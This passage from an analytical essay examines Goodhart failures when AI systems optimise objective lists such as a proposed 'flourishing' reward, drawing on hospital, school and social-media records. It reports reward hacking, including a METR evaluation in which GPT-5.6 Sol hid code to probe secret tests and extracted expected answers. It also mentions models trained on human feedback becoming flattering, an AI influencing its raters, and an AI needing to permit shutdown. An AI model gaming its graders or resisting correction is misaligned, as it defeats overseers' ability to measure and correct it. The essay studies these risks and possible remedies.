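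A study that involved doctors more closely had more encouraging results. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to advise on hospital patients. The model was given each patient's record up to a certain point. A second model, which also had access to what the hospital did next, wrote a question about that point and a checklist for grading the answer. Four physicians helped validate the method by editing checklists, grading answers and comparing pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. On the full set of test cases, the final model met 73.6 per cent of the criteria for good answers, against 68.2 per cent for GPT-5, and incurred slightly fewer deductions for unsafe advice. However, an AI grader produced those figures using the same kind of checklist that had supplied the reward in training.

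Each checklist was based on what happened to a real patient, so listing relevant-sounding facts probably earned fewer marks. But the hospital's next step isn't always the best one, and the researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. They were also testing their own system. Training on the checklists alone raised its score from 75.3 to 78.0 per cent, and most of the total rise, to 84.9 per cent, came from blending the trained model with the original. Its answers were also nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, so the tendency towards long answers remained.

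Studies that directly compare AI graders with doctors give mixed results. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two independent clinicians and four AI judges mark the same 50 answers. All four AI judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician, though the difference from the other clinician was less clear. The two clinicians agreed only moderately, so a grader cannot closely match both.

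*AI Consilium* (2026) cites research in which AI graders agreed well with people about summaries of medical records, a fairly constrained task. It also cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI graders on real cases. However, AI graders are not always lenient. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, deliberately uses the stricter of its two automated graders for its main scores.

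A grader's agreement with doctors before training is also limited evidence about what happens during training. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake, so errors that were rare in the original answers can become common. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) used other models to re-mark its trained system's answers, but acknowledges that this does not fully rule out bias in the reward. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports better results with criteria that doctors had edited than with the unedited drafts, and attributes this partly to less exploitation of vague items. Involving more doctors probably helps, but the decisive check would be for independent clinicians to compare answers from before and after training, and preferably to follow what happened to patients.

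### Practice scores in a mathematics class

AI can also make a measure of learning less reliable when nobody has trained it on that measure. Bastani and co-authors ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, PNAS, 2025). During math practice sessions, some students could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some could use a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some had only their books and notes.

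The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. The students then sat an exam without help. Compared with students who had never had AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower, and the hint-giving group did about as well.

Practice scores normally reflect what a student knows because the student has to produce the answers, and the chatbot removed that need. The unaided exam was the audit measure. Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that the chatbot harmed learning as well as inflated practice scores, at least over the short period of the experiment. But the chatbot's developers had not optimized it for practice scores, and the students were not seeking a reward for them. The experiment therefore shows how easily AI can make a score stop reflecting knowledge, but it doesn't show what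 a system trained to maximize the score would do.

### Two systems already in use

In the best-known example of a misspecified health measure in a deployed algorithm, American hospitals in the 2010s used a commercial program to decide which patients should get extra help with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer and co-authors, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the program gave the same score.

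The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the hospitals treated that as a prediction of need. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the program scored them as needing less. Obermeyer and co-authors calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

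The cost predictions were accurate, and nobody had gamed them. Cost was already a poor match for need before the program began, so the indicator was badly chosen rather than made unreliable by becoming a target. It still did harm once hospitals acted on it, because healthier patients got help ahead of sicker ones. Replacing the indicator removed most of the problem, which supports the view that specifying measures better is often worth the effort.

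In a past attempt to promote well-being, Facebook put more optimization pressure on an indicator. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by Partnership on AI, describes how the company decided around the end of 2017 that its news feed should encourage "meaningful social interactions". Research had linked active contact with friends to well-being and passive scrolling to envy.

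The company could not observe well-being, so it surveyed thousands of users about which interactions they found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and used the predictions to rank posts. The rankings could fail to reflect well-being if users misjudged what was meaningful, the model mispredicted their answers, or meaningful interactions did not make users better off.

Facebook accepted a drop in use, estimating that related changes affecting video cut time spent on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. But as Partnership on AI points out, the company published no evaluation of whether anyone's well-being improved.

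In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked documents in which Facebook researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Publishers and political parties had begun to write angrier posts because those drew more comments and shares. The ranking counted angry arguments as interaction, even though they are a poor sign of friendship. The documents are good evidence that people adapted to the measure, as Campbell would have expected, but they don't establish that users' well-being fell overall.

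### When a model goes after the test itself

The models that Gao and colleagues studied could exploit a scorer's errors only by producing answers that happened to score well. Recent models can write and run programs, so they can look for the scoring code or the expected answers.

METR (2026), which tests the abilities of leading AI models, detected cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

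| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a skill the tasks weren't meant to measure. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

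The inflated measure here was one of ability, and the inflation harmed no one's health or knowledge. But the results were harder to audit than those of a school exam, because METR could exclude only the tricks it recognized, and any it missed would have counted as skill. In August, METR reported that agents in a separate cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

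## What the institutional record predicts for an AI with an objective list

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose that AI systems should pursue human flourishing, which they define by something close to an objective list. They describe flourishing as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their surroundings. They divide it into six dimensions and suggest indicators for each, some based on self-reports and others on behaviour or existing records.

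| Dimension | What people report | What behaviour and records show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Health, pain, sleep | Healthy life expectancy, preventable deaths, sickness absence |
| Emotional | Life satisfaction, anxiety, stress | Access to mental-health care, suicide rates |
| Financial | Worry about ordinary expenses, job security | Debt, savings, unemployment |
| Relational | Loneliness, belonging, trust | Social isolation, volunteering, civic participation |
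| Spiritual | Meaning, hope, inner peace | Religious or contemplative practice |
| Planetary | Connection to nature, quality of surroundings | Emissions, air quality, biodiversity |

Total flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions. Ruan and colleagues would have an AI system maximize

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is the profit, engagement or output that developers pursue now. As AI makes goods more abundant, β would approach 1, so that flourishing became the dominant part of the objective.

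Ruan and colleagues have not tested the framework or calibrated its weights, and they warn against treating it as a ready-made reward function. They would normally approve an AI project only if it raised total flourishing compared with what would have happened otherwise, kept every dimension above an agreed minimum, and caused no affected group an unacceptable loss. The result would also have to hold under other weights and measures, and no feasible alternative could do better. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI that raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy, security and contact with colleagues. The company would have to redesign the project even though it is profitable.

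These conditions protect people better than the formula does. If the six weights are equal, a change that adds 12 points to financial well-being and subtracts 6 from relational well-being raises F by 1. The conditions might block that change, but a system maximizing R would make it. Ruan and colleagues say their measure should not become an "autonomous scalar objective", yet R is a single number for an AI system to maximize.

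### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting Goodhart failures from such a system can be put as follows:

1. Any list that people specify for an AI will omit some goods or rely on imperfect indicators.
2. A capable AI would apply more optimization pressure to the indicators than institutions do.
3. Enough pressure turns the gap between the indicators and the goods into harm.

If all three premises are true, an AI that maximizes such a list will eventually make people worse off. Schools and hospitals provide good evidence for the first premise and some for the third, but almost none for the second, which is about AI.

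### A model that understands what the list is for

The flourishing list illustrates the first premise. Its six dimensions omit knowledge, one of Parfit's examples of an objective good, and some of its indicators are ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues note that heavier use of support services may mean that more people are in trouble or that more of them can get help. An official can look into which it is, but an optimizer has to be set in advance to push the number up or down.

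The need for fast feedback leads to worse indicators. Ruan and colleagues consider surveys too slow and costly for organizations adopting AI quickly, so they add administrative and behavioural data that can be tracked in real time. An AI system that learns from frequent feedback would therefore depend heavily on the kind of routine records that staff in Phoenix and Chicago falsified.

However, a capable model may understand an indicator's purpose. Today's language models can explain why it was wrong to coach the Texarkana pupils on the test answers. A model with that understanding might treat sickness absence as a sign of illness and refuse to lower it by pressuring sick people to come to work.

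People can understand a purpose without acting on it. The Texarkana contractors presumably knew what schools were for, and the managers at Bristol Eye Hospital presumably knew that follow-up appointments mattered, but both groups did what their targets rewarded. Training a model to maximize F would likewise reward it for F, whatever it understood about F's purpose.

The objection does refute a narrower claim, that every AI given a list must follow it literally. Developers could build a system that treats the list as evidence of what people want and asks them when the list seems to conflict with their wishes. The argument would not apply directly to that system, because it would not be maximizing a specified list, but its designers would still have to define what people want.

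A model's understanding could also improve the list before anyone uses it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends that designers imagine how people might game a metric before they introduce it. A model that has read about heart surgeons and ambulance records should be good at this, and it doesn't need any power to act on the metric to do it.

### Pressure without self-interest

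Hospital managers hid long waits to protect their jobs, and teachers drilled pupils to win prizes. An AI system has no salary or career. If institutional gaming comes from self-interest, the record may be of little use for predicting how a system that lacks it will behave.

This objection is partly right. Self-interest explains much of the outright falsification in the record, and a system that developers had successfully trained to be honest might keep better records than a frightened manager. But not all failures came from self-interest. New York's teachers seem to have inflated marks to help their pupils, and the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide wanted their patients to live.

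Reinforcement learning can also produce Goodhart failures without a selfish learner, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score, including the half-complete medical answers that a weak grader accepted. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden test answers, which shows that a recent model can exploit the scoring itself but doesn't establish why it did so.

Self-interest can also restrain gaming. Teachers get tired, fear being caught, and may think a small bonus isn't worth the trouble of working out the formula. An AI system can try far more strategies than a school can, and its developer would have to build in any reluctance to game the measure that teachers feel naturally.

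Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives two reasons to expect proxies to fail more badly with AI. Developers often train AI systems under heavy optimization pressure, which will probably increase if they keep using more computing power. And a system deployed worldwide can do more harm than one person pursuing the wrong number. Copies of one system may also differ less from one another than institutions do. If one hospital cuts follow-up appointments, the hospital in the next town may not, but a single AI system managing appointments for both could make the same mistake in each.

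These reasons make the second premise plausible for systems that developers optimize hard. They don't make it true of every capable AI, because a developer can build a capable system without optimizing it hard for any particular measure. A model that advises a health minister on six indicators is under less pressure to improve them than one that runs the health service and learns from the results.

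In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain that incompetence protects people from a bad objective, and that this protection disappears as the system becomes more capable. They study an AI that has full knowledge of how its actions affect the world and pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary score based on what its camera sees may rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images.

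Marklund and colleagues say that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They warn about objectives that stay fixed while the system becomes extremely capable. Governments revise targets too, though often slowly. People could revise an AI's list in time only if they noticed the harm soon enough and the system let them intervene.

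### Targets that did good

England's four-hour target probably saved lives, and pressure on the worst-rated Texas schools seems to have raised their pupils' later earnings. These results suggest that imperfect targets don't always do harm.

Defenders of the third premise have to concede these cases, because moderate pressure on an imperfect indicator can do a lot of good. The premise is about what happens under enough pressure, so they need to explain what makes further pressure harmful.

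Neth argues that people often need a proxy to decide anything at all, so simplifying a value isn't a mistake in itself. It becomes a problem when the proxy omits a good that competes for resources with the goods it includes, because maximizing the proxy then drives the omitted good to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states.

Driving an omitted good to its minimum isn't always a disaster, so Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is currently above its minimum, and every attainable state with that good at its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximizing the proxy will then leave people worse off than doing nothing. Unlike the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, Actual Balance doesn't require that life could get worse without limit.

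Neth illustrates the idea with a society that cares equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so its total value is x + y. Limited resources mean 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, and neither good can fall below zero. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximizing happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 |
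| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 |

Optimizing the same proxy equally far harms the society that was doing well and slightly helps the one that was doing badly. The second society could have done much better if the optimizer had stopped early. If the optimizer first used spare resources to raise happiness from 2 to 4 while leaving beauty at 2, total value would reach 6 before falling to 4.25.

This fits the record reasonably well, since the schools and hospitals where targets helped seem to have been doing too little of what the targets rewarded. It also suggests which goods a flourishing target would endanger most. If people need some knowledge to stay healthy and earn a living, preserving that knowledge would help a system maximize health and income. The objective would not protect knowledge that serves neither purpose, such as an understanding of ancient history.

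Even a small error can matter when the optimizer is powerful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings from 0 to 1.

| Setting | People's rating | The AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
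| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings but chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a single misjudged state can lead to such a catastrophe, however many states there are.

The theorem shows that a catastrophic error is possible, but not that it is likely. If the AI had instead overrated the setting in which only the second train turns, the result would have been a delay. Neth's result describes the end of the process, but not how soon the harm begins. The third premise therefore holds for goods that satisfy Actual Balance and systems that optimize without restraint. The institutional record doesn't show where the turning point would be for an AI, because laws, professional duties and limited effort usually stop institutions well short of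 the extreme.

### Five predictions

The table shows what the institutional record suggests an AI would do if developers optimized it hard for a list of measured goods. It also shows what would count as evidence against each prediction, so that the argument can be tested.

| Prediction | Institutional basis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured goods are neglected | Bristol Eye Hospital cancelled follow-up appointments to see new patients sooner | Independent checks find that omitted goods hold steady or improve as the score rises |
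| Results bunch just above any minimum | New York exam marks and English ambulance times | Results stay smoothly spread around the minimum, although the system could have moved borderline cases |
| Easy cases get the most help | Surgeons took healthier patients after states published their death rates | The hardest cases gain as much as the others, and nobody disappears from the count |
| Records are altered | Chicago answer sheets and Phoenix waiting times | Independent records continue to match, although the system had the access to change its own |
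| Early gains give way to harm | Moderate blood-sugar targets prevented damage to small vessels, but near-normal ones did not reduce deaths | Independently measured welfare keeps rising at the highest pressure tested |

The first prediction, that uncounted goods will be neglected, transfers best to AI because it requires neither dishonesty nor a threshold. It follows whenever goods compete for resources and the objective counts only some of them. Evaluators need to check whether the goods compete before they expect neglect, because in Andhra Pradesh pupils did better in unrewarded subjects too.

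An AI with an objective list is also likely to favour people who are easy to help, because helping them raises the total with fewer resources. Campbell describes an American employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When offices judged staff by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. Ruan and colleagues would judge projects partly by their "return on flourishing", the gain in F divided by its cost. A programme that adds 2 points for $100 scores higher than one that adds 10 points for $1,000, so an AI that maximized the ratio would prefer the first even if the second helped people in much greater need. The proposal allows weights that favour disadvantaged people, which could reverse that ranking.

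Bunching depends on the form of the target. A system that maximized F alone would have no minimum to aim at, but the floors that protect each dimension would create one. That isn't a good reason to remove the floors, because bunching is a useful warning sign and a result honestly raised to the minimum is an improvement.

Whether an AI will alter records is harder to predict because it depends on what the system can access and how developers have trained it. The last prediction has the weakest institutional basis, since the blood-sugar trials differed in their patients and outcomes as well as their targets. Its best support comes from AI experiments in which a reward model's score kept rising while a separate score peaked and fell. Developers could test it by increasing optimization pressure in small steps and checking goods the objective leaves out.

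### Asking people instead

Measuring people's attitudes might seem to avoid the difficulty of listing goods. A developer could tell an AI to raise reported life satisfaction, or to produce whatever people approve of, and let each person decide what matters.

Campbell expected targets of this kind to be corrupted too. He compared social indicators with votes. If officials used opinion surveys to judge local services, and respondents knew it, political organizations would campaign for particular answers and people would try to stuff the survey like a ballot box. Respondents would exaggerate their complaints or follow the published results of earlier surveys. Campbell was predicting what would happen in politically organized neighbourhoods, not reporting findings, and he still thought surveys would be useful with proper safeguards.

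An AI poses another problem because it may talk to the people whose answers determine its score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) infers from Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models that the easiest way for a capable system to raise such a score may be to influence the people who supply it, though Gao and colleagues did not test this. Neth cites evidence that language models trained on human feedback become flattering and deceptive because users like such responses.

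Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and co-authors assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that varied in how flattering they were. People with the more flattering chatbots reported less satisfaction with their in-person social contact and were more likely to return to the chatbots. An approval target could reward a chatbot for that preference even as the person's friendships suffered.

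Objective and subjective targets therefore carry different risks. Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce loneliness. If the city counts evenings spent in company, the AI may arrange gatherings of people who have nothing to say to each other. If it asks residents how lonely they feel, the AI may become their companion, and they may feel less lonely while seeing their friends less. Ruan and colleagues recognize this second danger, noting that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while they spend less time with loved ones or have fewer people to call when they are ill.

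Better verification doesn't protect an objective count from Goodhart failures. Early in the Vietnam War, according to Campbell, American and South Vietnamese forces gave unbelievably high estimates of enemy casualties. The Americans then switched to counting bodies left on the battlefield, which gave a lower figure that people could check. But commanders also used the count to judge individual units. This gave soldiers a reason to kill more people, and even an accurate count could reward killing civilians. Campbell saw the massacre of villagers at My Lai as a result.

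On an objective list theory, changing someone's answer without improving their life only inflates the measure. A hedonist or a desire theorist may disagree in some cases, because a new feeling or desire might itself affect how well the person's life goes. But even a hedonist should object if people report happiness they don't feel.

The two kinds of indicator are most useful when one is used to check the other. What English patients remembered about their waits was informative partly because hospitals gained nothing from the answers. Ruan and colleagues combine both kinds in F, which makes F harder to raise by a single trick, but rewarding both means that neither is left as an independent check. A developer who adopted their list would do better to keep some of the surveys out of the objective.

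### Remedies with evidence behind them

Independent marking has the best evidence behind it. In New York, the bunching of scores around the pass mark disappeared after schools stopped marking their own pupils' papers, although the pass mark stayed the same. For AI, the equivalent is to keep the system from editing the records or the program that produces its score, and to have someone other than its developer run the evaluation.

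Campbell recommended studying what brings corruption to light and building those conditions into institutions. An outside evaluator exposed the coaching in Texarkana, and in a later trial of performance contracts in Seattle, the teachers' union, which presumably had little reason to protect the contractors, acted as watchdog. The World Bank's treatment of China's ranking suggests that outsiders are less reliable when they depend on the people they assess. An evaluator of AI systems therefore should not need the developer's approval to stay in business.

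Audit measures that aren't rewarded are good at revealing inflated scores. Household surveys exposed inflated vaccination figures, and criteria withheld from training revealed that a medical model had become less appropriate as its score rose. But an audit can become a target unintentionally. If a developer trains 100 versions of a system and releases the one with the best audit result, the developer has optimized for the audit by best-of-100 sampling. The developer then needs another measure, not used in the selection, to check the chosen version.

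Evaluators also need to check numbers against what people close to the service have seen. Campbell wanted them to collect the judgements of staff, clients and their families systematically. If these judgements contradicted the figures, he thought evaluators should distrust the figures until they understood why. At Mid Staffordshire, patients and relatives recognized poor care that officials had missed.

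The evidence on using several indicators is less encouraging. Campbell expected them to help, though he noted that the management writer V. F. Ridgway doubted it. Manheim gives the example of a school scored only on reading and arithmetic, where adding even a rough measure of science and art may stop the school from dropping them. More indicators don't help if the same trick works on all of them, as when a school that cheats on two tests could cheat the same way on five. England's star ratings covered about 50 kinds of targets and still gave the eye hospital no reason to protect follow-up appointments.

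Some indirect evidence supports keeping measures secret or changing them. In Andhra Pradesh, most test questions were new each year and pupils' gains carried over to other subjects, while Texas reused a familiar test format and had inflated scores. The two programmes differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of new questions. Manheim warns that secret measures become known as people see who gets rewarded, and that hidden rules can seem unfair. An AI may discover the rules much faster than a school would, and the agents METR examined seemed to be trying to work out how their scorer worked.

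### Remedies that rest mainly on models

Manheim also suggests choosing some weights at random, or only after everyone has acted. Random weights may discourage a person who dislikes risk from putting all their effort into one indicator, but they have much less effect on an AI that maximizes its expected score. If a coin toss decides whether health or income counts, the AI's expected score is the same as if each counted for half, so it will make the same choices. Random selection is more useful for saving money. An evaluator who can't afford to measure ten goods every month can measure two chosen at random, and the AI still has a reason to attend to all ten.

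Developers could also revise the list as conditions change, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method requires them to know how much each good matters at every stage. Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which is to optimize until life seems to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. People need to know only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge when harm takes years to appear or has another cause. Stopping also works only if the AI lets people switch it off.

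The most direct response to the third premise is to limit optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the right limit on capability averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one of 1,000 plans is disastrous, but an error gives it the highest score. A maximizer will choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 5 per cent, or 50 plans, has a 1 in 50 chance of doing so.

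That is a large improvement for one decision, but the chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions of the same kind would be about 87 per cent. A quantilizer also gives up some of the benefit when the highest-scoring plan is the best. The reward-model experiments give some support to early stopping, but the experimenters could see when to stop because they had built the standard of quality themselves.

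Institutions already use a simpler limit, which is to set an acceptable level instead of seeking the maximum. Manheim argues that this can reduce excessive pressure but gives people no reason to improve once they reach the level. A limit can also become a new target. He reports that after regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible.

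Developers can also judge an AI's actions directly instead of rewarding their results. Marklund and colleagues give the example of training a system to imitate people. This approach also has some support from the medical experiments, where the model that imitated sample answers gave more appropriate advice than those trained on checklists. But a system limited to imitation may never find a cure that no doctor has thought of, and such discoveries are a large part of what people hope to get from advanced AI.

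The most cautious option is to measure flourishing without rewarding the AI for it. Manheim recommends using metrics to diagnose problems but warns that they easily become instruments of control. England introduced a phonics check to identify children who might struggle to read, and schools were soon judged on the results. Ruan and colleagues plan randomized trials of how AI use affects people's social lives and want such trials to include a group that doesn't use AI. Those trials will be most informative if developers have not already trained the systems to raise the same measures.
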